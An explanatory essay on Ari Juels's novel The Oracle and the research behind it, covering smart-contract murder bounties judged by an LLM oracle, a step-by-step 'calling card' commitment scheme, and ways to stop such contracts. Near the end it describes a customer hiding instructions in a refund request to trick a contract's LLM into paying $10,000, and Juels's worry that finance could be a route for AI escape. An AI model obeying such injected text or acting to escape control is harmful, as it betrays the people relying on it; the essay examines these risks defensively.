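# Ari Juels's Novel The Oracle (2024): A Murder Bounty Run by a Smart Contract

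## The story, its author and the technology it assumes

*The Oracle* is a thriller by Ari Juels, a computer scientist who works on cryptography and blockchains. In the plot, a program offers money for the killing of named people, detects from news reports when one of them has died, and pays the killer. Nobody, including the people who released it, can simply switch it off. Talos Press, a science fiction imprint of Skyhorse Publishing, published the book on 20 February 2024, and a Korean edition followed three months later, according to Juels's website.

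### Blockchains, smart contracts and oracles

The story assumes three pieces of technology, all of which exist and are mostly used for routine tasks. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can alter. The best-known blockchains record who owns which cryptocurrency. According to *Outsmarting Smart Contracts* (Kovács, 2024), a review in a Hungarian economics journal, the novel's hero likens a blockchain to a digital bulletin board. Everyone can read the board, and nobody can take a notice down.

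A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when its coded conditions are met. Suppose a farmer wants insurance against a late frost. The farmer pays a fee, and an insurer puts $5,000 into a smart contract. If a named weather service reports a temperature below freezing at the nearest station on any night in April, the contract sends the $5,000 to the farmer. If April ends without such a report, the money goes back to the insurer. Once the contract is running, neither side can change the terms, and the insurer cannot delay payment.

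Juels granted in an interview with CoinDesk (2024) that a company could run the same program on its own server. But the program would then depend on a single company's machines, he said, someone could censor it, and the rules might change partway through. A smart contract protects the farmer against these risks, and that protection is just as useful to someone who sets up a contract for a worse purpose.

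The frost contract cannot measure the temperature itself, because a smart contract can read only what is on its own blockchain. Programmers call this the oracle problem, and Dave Peck and colleagues, in a critique excerpted on niepelt.ch, count it among the serious flaws of the technology. The restriction exists because all the computers that keep the record have to run the program and reach the same result, and they might not if each looked up the temperature for itself at a slightly different moment.

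An oracle is a service that brings facts from the outside world to a smart contract. In the farmer's case, it fetches the reading from the weather service and writes it onto the blockchain. The contract pays if the oracle reports frost, whatever the weather was really like. If the station's thermometer is broken or someone has tampered with the oracle, the farmer can collect $5,000 after a mild night. The novel's premise replaces the frost with a death and the weather service with newspapers, which is why its FBI takes such an interest in oracles.

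### The plot

The unnamed narrator of Juels's *The Oracle* (2024) is a middle-aged developer at a New York blockchain company. The publisher describes him as "schlubby" and more interested in dark chocolate than in the consequences of what he builds. Kharif writes in a Bloomberg newsletter, *New Thriller From Cornell's Ari Juels Imagines Weaponizing Blockchain*, that the narrator still wears T-shirts his ex-wife bought twenty years ago. He develops oracles in an office on a Manhattan skybridge and blogs about technology in his spare time.

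Diane Duménil, an FBI special agent who investigates art crime, comes to him about a group called the Delphians. They are anonymous, present themselves as worshippers of Apollo, and have released what the novel calls a rogue contract, a smart contract that offers a reward for a crime. This one offers $10,000 for the death of a European archaeology professor. As Kovács points out, that could pass for a bad joke on the internet until someone murders the first target and collects the money.

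A second contract follows. Wendy Grossman's net.wars review of *The Oracle*, which gives the fullest account of the story, puts the reward at $700,000 for a list of seven targets. The developer learns that his name is at the top, for supposedly desecrating Apollo. He has a few days to work out who wrote the code.

The other half of the plot concerns stolen art. In chapters set in ancient Greece, Juels tells how people removed sacred objects from the temple at Delphi and hid them. In the present, the developer helps Duménil track some of them down. A New Jersey mafia family kidnaps the developer and wants him to make them millions in cryptocurrency at once, with help from the family's computer-genius child. The supporting cast includes a young cryptocurrency enthusiast, a manager at a leading investment bank and a researcher with a passion for Greek mythology. Much of the action consists of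 people pressing buttons on computers. Juels seems to have known that this was a problem, since Blockworks' *How a smart contract gets away with murder* reports that he sets the most important button-press on a glass bridge in a thunderstorm.

The novel also features an exotic kind of loan, the multi-block flash loan. An ordinary flash loan lets a trader borrow a large sum without putting up any money, provided the trader repays it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, so the lender runs little risk. Traders use such loans to profit from price differences between markets. A multi-block flash loan stays open across several blocks, the batches in which a blockchain adds new records. Kovács explains that this gives the borrower time for more complicated trades, but also creates more opportunity for the repayment to go wrong.

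The reviewers mostly avoid revealing the ending. Blockworks reveals that no god has come back to life inside the internet. Kovács doesn't reveal who the Delphians are but says that one message of the book is to look first at one's immediate surroundings, which seems to hint that the culprit is someone close to the hero.

### Who does the killing

The smart contract in the novel holds a reward, and people commit murder to get it. CoinDesk's interview, *What's at the Intersection of Crypto and AI?* (2024), ran with a line about "how smart contracts can kill", which could give the wrong idea of the threat, because the contract itself commits no violence. It resembles a "wanted" poster with the cash attached, and the people who post it, fund it and act on it are as responsible as they would be with paper and banknotes. The technology reduces the killer's need to trust the client. A killer who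 answers an ordinary advertisement has to worry that the client won't pay, whereas here the money is already in the contract and the client cannot take it back on a whim.

AI also has a smaller part in the novel than one might expect. The notes to *Chainlink*, Epicenter's podcast interview with Juels, describe the novel as exploring what happens when "rogue large language models or AI agents bend the Law". A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can read a news report and answer questions about it. An AI agent takes actions, such as spending money, with little or no human direction. In the accounts that Juels and his reviewers give, AI's only job in the scheme is to read the news, and none of them credits an AI with designing the contract. Grossman remarks in net.wars that the fictional code is flawless, but she offers this as a reason why such contracts may never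 become feasible.

Juels is partly responsible for the confusion. He told CoinDesk that the financial system could be "a vector of AI escape", meaning that an AI agent in control of money could affect the physical world without controlling a robot or a power plant. His research has since moved in this direction, and *Selected press coverage of my work* lists several articles from 2025 and 2026 about AI agents that trade or spend cryptocurrency. His warning is about software that chooses its own actions, but the rogue contract chooses nothing, because people wrote the list of targets and the rule for payment. The warning about AI also came late to the book. Juels told Kharif that he had not set out to write a cautionary tale, and that the landscape changed when ChatGPT appeared, after he had started writing.

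### Juels and his earlier novel

Juels's career matches his plots unusually closely for a thriller writer. He earned a degree in Latin literature and mathematics from Amherst College in 1991 and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 1996. He then spent seventeen years at RSA, a security company named after a widely used encryption method, finally as chief scientist. Some of his work from that period involves deceiving intruders. For example, he and Ronald Rivest, the R in RSA, proposed "honeywords", decoy passwords stored next to the real one so that a thief who tries a decoy sets off an alarm.

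He joined Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, in 2014 and began working on blockchains. There he helped design an oracle called Town Crier, which Chainlink, a company that builds oracles, took over in 2018. He has been chief scientist at Chainlink Labs since 2020, and the smallest unit of Chainlink's cryptocurrency is called a juel, according to the biography on AbeBooks' *Ari Juels*. His CV lists the Town Crier paper, which describes how to build a good oracle, in the proceedings of a 2016 security conference. The next paper in the same proceedings is his study of criminal smart contracts, which describes what criminals might do with an oracle and gave him the idea for the novel.

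*The Oracle* is Juels's second novel. Emerald Bay Books published his first, *Tetraktys*, in 2009, and it won an International Book Award the following year. Its title refers to a triangle of ten points sacred to the followers of Pythagoras. Its hero, Ambrose Jerusalem, is a Berkeley graduate student who knows cryptography and the classics, and the National Security Agency recruits him to investigate a string of odd computer break-ins. In one of them, according to the synopsis, an oracular voice from a computer charges the corrupt president of the International Monetary Fund with crimes against divine numerology.

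A Pythagorean cult that has learned to factor numbers is behind the break-ins. net.wars describes the cult as factoring "prime numbers", which must be a slip, since a prime's only factors are 1 and itself. RSA encryption is safe only as long as it is too hard to find the two primes that were multiplied to make a very large number, so a cult with a quick way to do this could read many secrets.

Kovács is probably wrong to call Juels the "co-author" of *Tetraktys* and to date it to 2010. Juels's CV lists him as the only author, and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Tetraktys is the Best Cryptographic Novel Ever* (2009) reviewed it in October 2009 as a first novel by Juels alone.

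In both books, an ancient cult turns up in modern computing and a government agency needs a cryptographer. The threat in *Tetraktys* is a secret mathematical discovery, while in *The Oracle* it is a published program. Once the Delphians have released their code, exposing the conspiracy does not by itself remove the danger.

The book draws so much on Juels's working life that readers will look for real people in it. Juels denies having written a roman à clef, a novel that portrays real people under invented names. Vitalik Buterin does appear under his own name, though, in a unicorn-themed shirt. He co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain that brought smart contracts into wide use. CoinDesk also spotted a reference to the plaid shirts of Sergey Nazarov, Chainlink's chief executive. The hero works on oracles, as Juels does, and the skybridge office recalls one where Juels used to work. Juels seems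 to enjoy the resemblance more than he hides it. The hero even says he doesn't bother with the papers of a certain Cornell professor because he can predict what will be in them.

### The two oracles of the title

Engineers were calling these data services oracles before Juels wrote his novel. In passages that Grossman quotes in net.wars, he says the Oracle of Delphi "revealed divine truth in response to human questions", while a blockchain oracle is a source of truth for queries from smart contracts. He told CoinDesk that both are meant to be "definitive sources of truth". The Greeks believed the Oracle of Delphi drew its authority from Apollo, the god of truth, whereas a blockchain oracle draws its authority from websites that people regard as reliable.

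"Definitive" matters here as much as "truth". Greek cities with no common government consulted the same shrine, and an answer from Delphi could settle a question because they all respected the source. A blockchain oracle does something similar for the farmer and the insurer, who may distrust each other completely but have agreed beforehand which weather source to accept. Kovács notes that Juels keeps returning to the image of a bridge, and that his hero describes oracles as bridges between the real world and the closed world of the blockchain. She reads Delphi as a similar bridge between people and the god.

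The comparison fails in one respect, because Delphi was famous for ambiguous answers and a smart contract cannot act on one. In Herodotus's history, King Croesus asks whether he should attack Persia, hears that he will destroy a great empire if he does, and goes on to destroy his own. A smart contract needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to reduce a messy event to one or the other before any money moves.

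Apollo also suits the plot because in Greek myth he is an archer whose arrows kill. Blockworks likes the idea of the god killing by smart contract instead of by arrow. It quotes a passage in which the narrator wonders how Apollo would appear if he woke in the twenty-first century, and imagines him shimmering into view in cyberspace while disciples gather in underground chatrooms. The narrator admits the idea has "a perverse allure".

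Juels explained the Greek chapters by telling CoinDesk that pervasive technology was making people lose "a certain sense of awe". He said that when Google or an AI agent can answer most of the questions that naturally occur to people, daily life has less mystery and they have to dig deeper to find it. Visitors to Delphi had to make a journey to put their question to a god. The developer in the novel builds systems that deliver answers automatically, and he thinks about what an oracle used to be only when he faces a cult of Apollo and a bounty on his life.

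## How the fictional contract works, and the research behind it

The Delphians' contract has to establish whether the murder happened and who was responsible before it can pay anyone. A frost insurance contract only has to check a temperature from the weather service, because it has the farmer's account details from the start. Someone who posts a public bounty doesn't know who will earn it. The killer has good reason not to give a name, and anyone who has read about the murder in the news can claim to have committed it.

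People imagined anonymous assassination markets well before smart contracts existed. Timothy May, a physicist, predicted "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion" in a 1988 manifesto, but according to net.wars, the main thing missing then was a payment system. Jim Bell's 1995 essay "Assassination Politics" proposed anonymous bets on the date of an official's death, which a killer could win by choosing the date. Someone still had to run the market, judge the bets and pay the winners.

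### The Ring of Gyges

*The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) examines whether smart contracts, programs that hold money and deal with people under pseudonyms, would make new kinds of crime practical. The title comes from a story in Plato's *Republic* about a shepherd called Gyges who finds a ring that makes him invisible, which raises the question of whether anyone would behave well if nobody could catch them. The paper circulated in August 2015, weeks after Ethereum launched, and appeared at a computer security conference in Vienna the following year.

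They worried that the trust smart contracts create, which makes them attractive to everyone else, would also help criminals. Criminals find it hard to do business with strangers because they can't sue a partner who cheats them. Juels told Simonite (2015), in *Bitcoin's Dark Side Could Get Darker*, that smart contracts were "the perfect vehicle for criminal acts" because they create trust where it is otherwise difficult to achieve. Gavin Wood, then Ethereum's chief technology officer, conceded to Simonite that people could use the platform illegally, but said legitimate companies were planning to use it too.

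The paper covers three kinds of crime: leaking confidential information, stealing cryptographic keys, and physical crimes such as arson and murder. The contract needs much more outside information for some of these than for others. It can check a stolen key mathematically by itself, but it needs outside information to confirm that a building has burned down.

According to the paper, Ethereum's existing programming language could already handle contracts for leaks, and contracts for stolen keys needed only a modest extension that developers already had in mind. Contracts for physical crimes were further off. They would be possible "given a sufficiently rich data-feed ecosystem", according to Brave New Coin's *Bitcoin and Criminal Smart Contracts*. Oracles supply those data feeds, so the part of the paper that became a thriller was the part that depended most on oracles nobody had yet built.

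Juels and his co-authors called for policy and technical safeguards while smart contracts were still a young technology. They thought a ban would not be sensible and probably not possible, and they expected smart contracts to have many legitimate uses. As net.wars notes, they also left some details out of the paper so that it would not help anyone create a working contract.

Bell introduced himself to the authors as the man behind "Assassination Politics" in an email headed *Fw: Your paper on criminal contracts*. He complained that they had not clearly separated victimless crimes from crimes with victims. He also asked whether they had considered the death-prediction market that appeared in July 2018 on Augur, a betting platform built on Ethereum, though he thought Augur's practices at the time made assassinations unlikely. According to Blockworks, the novel also mentions the Augur markets.

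### The red balloon

The clearest public explanation of the scheme is in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the connections between crypto and AI that came out two years after the novel. Juels edited it with Giulia Fanti of Carnegie Mellon University. The University of Bern (2026), one of the institutions involved, announced it in June as a guide for future research. The survey uses the novel's term, "rogue" smart contract, and mentions in a footnote that the earlier paper said "criminal".

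In the survey's example, someone offers a reward for vandalizing the Washington Monument, and a claimant plans to do it by flying a giant red balloon from the top. The scheme then has five steps:

1. **Commitment.** Before doing anything, the claimant seals the words "Red Balloon" in a cryptographic envelope and sends it to the contract.
2. **Event.** A giant red balloon flies from the monument, and the news reports it.
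3. **Disclosure.** The claimant opens the envelope, so that the contract now has the words "Red Balloon".
4. **Adjudication.** The contract asks an LLM, by way of an oracle, whether a red balloon features in recent news about vandalism at the monument.
5. **Payment.** The LLM answers yes, and the contract pays the claimant.

The balloon is a calling card, Juels and his colleagues' term for a detail of a crime that the culprit secretly commits to beforehand and that later shows who was responsible. The sealed envelope is a commitment, which hides a message from everyone else and prevents its author from changing it.

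Scientists used something like this long before computers. In the 1670s Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, which he unscrambled a couple of years later to read, in Latin, "as the extension, so the force". The jumble kept others from stealing the discovery in the meantime and let Hooke prove that he had already made it. But a clever rival might have solved the puzzle, and Hooke could in principle have rearranged the same letters into some other law. A cryptographic commitment makes both practically impossible.

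Suppose the balloon appears on television and a hundred people claim the reward that evening. Only one of them had sent in an envelope the day before that turns out to contain the words "Red Balloon". Knowing this detail proves nothing once the news is out, so the claimant must have submitted it beforehand. A blockchain is well suited to checking this because it records when the envelope arrived and nobody can backdate an entry.

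The scheme needs the envelope to hide the message and prevent the claimant from changing it. If the claimant wrote "Red Balloon" openly on the blockchain, a bystander could copy the words and claim the money, and the police could wait at the monument for a person with a balloon. If the claimant could change the message later, anyone could send in an envelope in advance and fill in the right answer after watching the news.

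The person who earns the reward wants to stay unknown, so the contract pays whoever opened the matching envelope without requiring a name.

### Where the scheme can fail

A well-chosen calling card proves that somebody knew about the plan in advance, but not that the claimant carried it out. Allen and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that it proves the claimant was responsible because nobody else could have known the detail. An accomplice, or someone who overheard the plan, could send in their own envelope and try to collect first. The survey suggests that such contracts could replace "honor among thieves", but a criminal with partners would still have to trust them not to claim the bounty themselves.

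The detail also has to be hard to guess, so "paint" would be a poor calling card for vandalism. If there were fifty equally likely ways to deface a monument, someone uninvolved in the crime could send in ten envelopes with different guesses and have a one-in-five chance of being right. But a detail that is too obscure may never reach the newspapers, leaving the contract nothing to compare it with. Detectives often withhold some detail of a crime from the press to test confessions, and if they withheld the calling card, the contract couldn't check it.

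The bounty contract would also pay out on a false news report, just as the frost contract would act on a reading from a broken thermometer. A reputable source is reliable enough for most purposes, but a bounty gives people a reason to corrupt it. Anyone able to plant a false story about a red balloon could send in the matching envelope beforehand and collect the reward for something that never happened.

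Even a truthful report can be misread. An article might say that the police had denied rumors of a red balloon, or that a child lost one at the foot of the monument on the day somebody else spray-painted it. The adjudicator has to recognize that neither article describes the event in the envelope, even though both contain the right words.

Mistakes of this kind are expensive because payments on a blockchain are generally final, whereas a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong person. If a contract paid a reward because of a newspaper's error, a correction the next morning would not bring the money back. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent $450,000 instead.

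The novel's version looks cruder than the survey's. According to net.wars, the people who issue the contract include trigger words that they expect to appear in a death announcement. When someone claims the bounty, the contract checks news sources for those words and pays only if it finds them. The words help establish that the target is dead, but they wouldn't distinguish a murder from a heart attack. They also don't identify the killer, because anyone can read the announcement.

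A calling card does that second job, and the novel's contract seems to use one too. When Kharif explains how such a program might work, the would-be killer first submits a few words describing the intended method, and the oracle later retrieves the news. Together, the two accounts describe a contract in which the sponsor's words show that the event happened and the claimant's words show who should be paid.

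### What language models changed

Matching trigger words doesn't require AI. Decades ago, software could already search a newspaper for a name and the word "died". But a contract that relied on such matches would also have paid out on an article saying that the professor's brother had died, or that the professor had written a book about someone who died. It would be easy to build but also easy to fool. To handle ordinary journalism, a contract needs software that can understand what an article says.

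A person doing the reading might refuse, take a bribe or get arrested, and a rogue contract is meant to avoid depending on such a person. Juels told CoinDesk that LLMs are "needed essentially to adjudicate" a rogue contract, to determine whether the crime occurred and who should receive the reward. By his description, the contract needs an LLM connected to a blockchain in a way that makes the LLM as hard to stop as the contract itself.

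Juels's estimates of how soon such contracts could exist have varied. In the abstract of a talk at MIT, he called criminal contracts feasible "in the near future" and included murder and arson among their uses, though *The Ring of Gyges* (2016) made the physical crimes conditional on better data feeds. When he first imagined the novel's scenario, he thought it was about twenty years away, but ChatGPT appeared as he was finishing the book.

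In February 2024, Juels told Kharif that the technology for the exact contract in the book did not exist yet but would in a few years. Two weeks later, he told CoinDesk that such contracts were "not possible with today's infrastructure" but were possible, or at least plausible, with today's technology. net.wars reports that he said the contracts are not feasible with today's technology and may never be.

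These statements conflict if "technology" means the same thing in each. He probably meant that the separate parts existed by 2024, including a model able to read the news, but that nobody had combined them into a dependable system. If so, the remaining obstacle is engineering, which is a less comforting conclusion than the one net.wars drew from the book.

Some of that engineering has since been done for ordinary purposes. Allen and colleagues write that most oracles still only pass on data, such as prices, that sources publish in a fixed format. Fully automated insurance has therefore been limited to simple triggers like a late flight, as in Fizzy, AXA's discontinued flight-delay insurance. With an LLM, a contract could in principle read a police report or a mechanic's inspection and decide whether to pay for a damaged car.

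Running a large model on the blockchain would be far too expensive, since computation there can cost several orders of magnitude more than in an ordinary data center. So the model runs elsewhere and an oracle brings back the answer. According to the survey, oracle systems such as Chainlink and Supra can already run programs off the blockchain and return the results with evidence that the programs ran correctly, and their operators can extend this to AI. The survey describes such uses as deployed but "emerging", and discusses rogue contracts with AI as a future risk.

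AI agents can also use smart contracts. Marino and Juels list several products that give agents a cryptocurrency wallet and let them deploy their own contracts. The Delphians need only the reverse, a contract that can consult a model. But both require connecting language models to blockchains, and many companies are now working on this.

The best evidence of how well a model would do as a judge comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events and someone must then decide what happened. Researchers at Chainlink Labs gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,660 finished bets to settle, and Allen and colleagues report that it got 89.3% right. The people who normally propose answers to UMA, the system that settles disputed bets of this kind, are right 98.2% of the time. UMA's own Truth Bot was right 75% of the time, although many of its errors came from answering before the deadline.

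Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question. GPT-4o settled 99.7% of the sports bets correctly, since there is a final score and an official place to look it up. Questions about which of two announcements came first were harder, as was one about how many times Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. Whether a balloon flew from the Washington Monument seems closer to a sports result. Deciding whether an article's "inflatable crimson sphere" matches the envelope's "Red Balloon" takes some judgment, but not much for a good model.

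GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is now a very old model. Current systems would almost certainly do better, and the weakness these figures show in the novel's premise is shrinking. But no model has an error rate of zero, and the survey suggests three ways to handle errors. Designers can use AI only where errors would cost little money, such as bets with small payouts. They can let people challenge an answer, as UMA does with a 48-hour window and, if necessary, a vote by its token holders. Or they can have the model decline to answer when it is unsure and pass those cases to a person.

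None of these remedies suits the Delphians very well. A reward of $700,000 is not a small payout, and the other two remedies bring back the human judge, who might object to the question. Comparing answers from several models would avoid this, but according to the survey, debate between models can reduce accuracy. The Delphians could also accept a few wrong payments, which would lose a legitimate insurer its customers but may not matter much to a murderous cult.

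### The multi-block flash loan

The novel's other piece of financial engineering is the flash loan. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025), a Bank of Canada paper, finds that highly sophisticated traders use ordinary flash loans for many practical purposes. Mandin describes them as having "zero default risk", since the blockchain cancels any loan the borrower doesn't repay at once.

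Juels's multi-block version lacks this protection. If the borrower fails to repay, the earlier blocks are already permanent, so the loan can't be cancelled. The lender needs another way to stop the borrower from keeping the money, such as restricting what the borrower can do with it during the loan.

The idea came from research by Juels's group, and the novel gave it a new use. The Blockworks reviewer, who had covered cryptocurrency for five years, warns that the explanations of these loans and of trusted hardware (chips designed to run a program without interference from their owner) may be too much for the everyday reader. The group has kept working on related problems. Juels's list of press coverage includes a 2025 article about Liquefaction, a system that lets people borrow digital tokens.

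## Whether such a contract could be stopped

Juels told CoinDesk that smart contracts are "at least in principle, unstoppable if they're coded to behave that way". A contract's makers have to choose to give up control of it, and even then only the code is unstoppable. The Delphians' contract also needs computers to run it, money that the killer can spend, newspapers that report the death and an oracle that reads them. People control all of these and could intervene in any of them, though some interventions would be much harder than others.

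### The code

Tornado Cash shows that even the developers of a smart contract can lose the power to change it. It is a "mixer", a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools many people's cryptocurrency and lets each person withdraw the amount they put in to a different account, which makes it hard for onlookers to link deposits to withdrawals. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains that the developers could at first update the pool contracts, but gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. This left at least twenty contracts that no one can ever change or control again.

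The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The listing prohibited dealings with the contracts but could not remove them from Ethereum. Six users sued, including one who had used the mixer to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would come after him.

A federal appeals court ruled in their favor on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the judges held that a program nobody can control is not property. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also carries out transactions by itself. According to the law firm Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals judges rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner.

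The Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, and government lawyers told the court in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot. The Treasury described the removal as discretionary, so it never conceded that the judges were right.

The ruling would be of limited use to the Delphians because it concerned sanctions law, and soliciting a murder is a crime whether or not anyone owns the program that pays for it. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* quotes the judges, who acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such technology outside the sanctions law but said that fixing the law was Congress's job. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning probably does not cover services that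 someone still partly controls.

Authorities could also act against Tornado Cash's developers more easily than against its code. By the time of the ruling, Dutch authorities had arrested one developer and US prosecutors had charged two others over money laundering. The FBI could arrest the Delphians too, if it found them, but that would not remove the bounty.

In one respect, Tornado Cash is harder to stop than the Delphians' contract would be, because it needs no information from outside the blockchain. Its pools release money after checking a password, whereas the Delphians' contract can't pay the bounty until an oracle reports a death.

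### The computers that run the blockchain

A blockchain's rules are in the software its operators install. If enough of them agree to install different software, they can take money out of a contract that nobody could otherwise alter, as Ethereum's operators did in 2016.

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. Investors had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, which was roughly a seventh of all ether. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and moved about a third of the money, which the fund's rules then locked up for several weeks. Some people argued that the attacker had only used the code as written. Most of the network disagreed, and in July its operators adopted a change that sent the money to a new contract for refunds. A minority rejected the change and kept running the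 unaltered record, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

Marino and Juels mention this "rollback" as one exception to the idea that nobody can reverse a blockchain. The operators moved the disputed money and left everyone else's transactions alone, so strictly speaking they did not roll anything back. The FBI would want something similar done with the bounty.

But the 2016 fork took a month of argument and split the network permanently, and the novel's hero has only a few days. Many of the people deciding in 2016 had their own money in the fund, and Ethereum was less than a year old. Far more businesses depend on it now, and getting them all to agree would probably be harder. A murder bounty would have fewer defenders than the attacker did, so I wouldn't rule out another fork, but the operators might have to do it repeatedly. As Kovács notes, the Delphians published their code, and anyone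 could post the contract again.

In *The Ring of Gyges*, Juels and his co-authors suggested a more orderly version of the same remedy, in which a blockchain's designers would give trustees, perhaps several authorities acting together, the power to remove a criminal contract. This would be quicker than persuading a whole network, and the trustees wouldn't need to know who had posted the contract. But users would have to trust them not to remove contracts merely because a government disliked them, and criminals could use a blockchain without trustees.

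A kill switch inside the contract is another option, and Marino and Juels recommend research on it for contracts that AI agents create. It works only if the contract's maker includes it, which the Delphians wouldn't do.

### The money

The killer eventually has to spend the reward, which gives the police a chance to identify them without anyone changing the blockchain. The accounts and amount for each payment stay on the public record forever. Willett points out that connecting an account to a person can also reveal that person's other payments.

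Exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, often have to identify their customers, and they can refuse funds from a known crime. Some issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze those coins. Allen and colleagues consider tracing and blacklisting effective against rogue contracts, except where privacy tools prevent tracing. Marino and Juels are more doubtful and note that money launderers still use stablecoins despite these controls.

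These measures are relatively cheap, since companies already use them against other crimes. Their main drawback is that they take effect after the murder. They might still deter a killer who doubted that the $700,000 would ever be spendable, but not one who was confident of getting away with it, or who believed in Apollo and didn't much care about the money.

### Deceiving the oracle

Newspapers could in theory withhold the information the contract needs by not reporting a death. But they would have to keep the news from the victim's community as well as from the killer, and a single obituary might trigger the payment.

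A false report is easier to arrange. In May 2018 Ukraine's security service staged the murder of the journalist Arkady Babchenko, saying this was necessary to expose a real plot against him. News organizations around the world reported his death, and the next day he walked into a press conference. An oracle that relied on news reports that night would have wrongly confirmed his death. Press freedom groups were angry because the stunt gave people a reason to doubt reports of real murders.

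The FBI in the novel asks the developer to hack his own system and deceive the oracle directly. In an exchange that Blockworks quotes, the FBI's side insists, "It is wrong to let a man be killed." The developer agrees, but he thinks it would be a greater wrong to subvert a system "free from interference by any government", even though his own name is at the top of the second list. He says, "We're building oracles to be the definitive sources of truth."

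The FBI has a strong case. People value accurate oracles because they are useful, so it is odd to protect the accuracy of one answer when that means letting someone die. Other systems stay trusted despite exceptions. Courts order banks to freeze accounts and phone companies to allow wiretaps, and most customers keep using both. A blockchain that reliably pays murderers would also lose the trust of ordinary users, and governments would have good reason to crack down on it.

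The developer's best reply is that bank customers know about court orders, while his oracle's users signed up because nobody could interfere with its reports. A farmer with a frost contract, for example, doesn't have to wonder whether the insurer has friends in government. If the developer falsifies one report for a good reason, other officials will ask him to do it again, including some from governments that call their critics terrorists. He would also have shown thieves that the oracle can be made to report false data, and a false price can be worth far more than $700,000 to them.

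I find the reply persuasive as an argument against building a secret way to falsify the oracle's reports, but less persuasive once the developer knows he can falsify them. If one employee can do this, the oracle's users already depend on his restraint, and refusing the FBI doesn't change that. He could save the man first, and then he ought to fix the weakness and tell people about it.

A lie also might not save anyone. If the oracle secretly refused to confirm a real death, the killer would go unpaid but would find this out only after the murder. To prevent the killing, the FBI would have to let potential killers know beforehand that the contract won't pay, or get the money out of it while the target is still alive. A false report of the target's death might get the money out, and everyone could then see that the reward was gone.

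The novel's Vitalik Buterin also suggests a counter-contract. It couldn't delete the original contract, but it could change people's incentives. For example, a larger reward for evidence against the killer would give any accomplice a reason to talk, and nobody would have to corrupt the oracle. Somebody would have to pay for the reward, though, and the Delphians could respond by raising their own offer.

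### Oracles that refuse

An oracle can also decline to answer. Under the safeguard that Allen and colleagues consider specific to rogue contracts, the AI model that reads the news for the oracle would refuse requests that appear to carry a high risk of abuse. Unlike lying, refusing gives the contract no false information and leaves the oracle's other answers as reliable as before. The developer might still object that an oracle is no longer neutral if it chooses which contracts to serve.

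The model needs to see more than the question. "Does this article mention a red balloon?" could come from a contract about a balloon festival. Checking the contract's code as well might reveal that a "yes" releases a reward for vandalizing the Washington Monument.

Questions about death are harder still, because life insurance and a bounty both depend on whether a particular person has died. The insurance pays a beneficiary whom the policy identified in advance, while the bounty pays a stranger who knew some detail of the death before it happened. A model that is given only the question can't tell the two contracts apart, and if it refused every question about death, life insurance contracts couldn't pay their beneficiaries.

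Even with access to the whole contract, the model will sometimes refuse a legitimate request (a false positive) and sometimes answer a criminal one (a false negative). Making the model stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Suppose an oracle receives a million requests a day, one of them from a bounty. If the model refuses one legitimate request in a thousand, it will refuse about a thousand that day and might still answer the one from the bounty. A person could review the refusals, but this would cost money and slow down payments.

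A refusal at the moment of payment also comes too late to save the victim, so the policy would have to be public and believable enough that a potential killer expected not to be paid. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle service without such safeguards would defeat the measure.

This safeguard is in some tension with what Juels has proposed for ordinary contracts. In *AI Safety for Smart Contracts Is AI Safety for the World*, Juels and Moroney (2024) imagine a woman called Alice who sells concert tickets through a smart contract and lets an LLM interpret her refund policy. They warn that the model's maker might update it without telling her, so that the contract starts rejecting refunds it used to allow, or that a customer might hide instructions in a refund request and trick the model into sending $10,000.

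They recommend three kinds of authentication. Each model should have an identifier that specifies its exact version and the environment it runs in. The information the model receives should come from trustworthy sources, such as weather and airline websites, instead of whatever a customer types. Users should show credentials or pay a fee, so that the operator can limit abuse.

The second and third would help against criminals. The first could also help criminals, because the Delphians would like to know that their model will behave next year as it does today. If a contract could require an old version that answers questions about bounties, releasing a safer version would not affect it. The oracle's operator would need to keep the right to stop serving the old version, which is an exception to the predictability Alice wanted.

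Juels has a professional interest in this debate. His employer, Chainlink Labs, builds oracles and could benefit if customers or regulators decided that oracles should screen contracts, though it would also have to turn away business and take the blame for mistakes. The oracle is still a sensible place for a safeguard, because a person or a model has to examine the crime there before the money moves. But someone without a stake in oracles might emphasize exchanges and ordinary police work more.

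### Juels's wider warning about AI

Juels told CoinDesk that the novel got him and his colleagues at Chainlink thinking about oracles as gatekeepers against AI as well as criminals. He worries that the financial system could be "a vector of AI escape", especially through cryptocurrency, which he considers particularly well suited to control by AI agents. He had only just begun to think about the problem, but he suggested that limits already in Chainlink's system for connecting blockchains could restrict a malicious agent, and he wondered whether the industry also needed ways to detect unusual behavior by AI.

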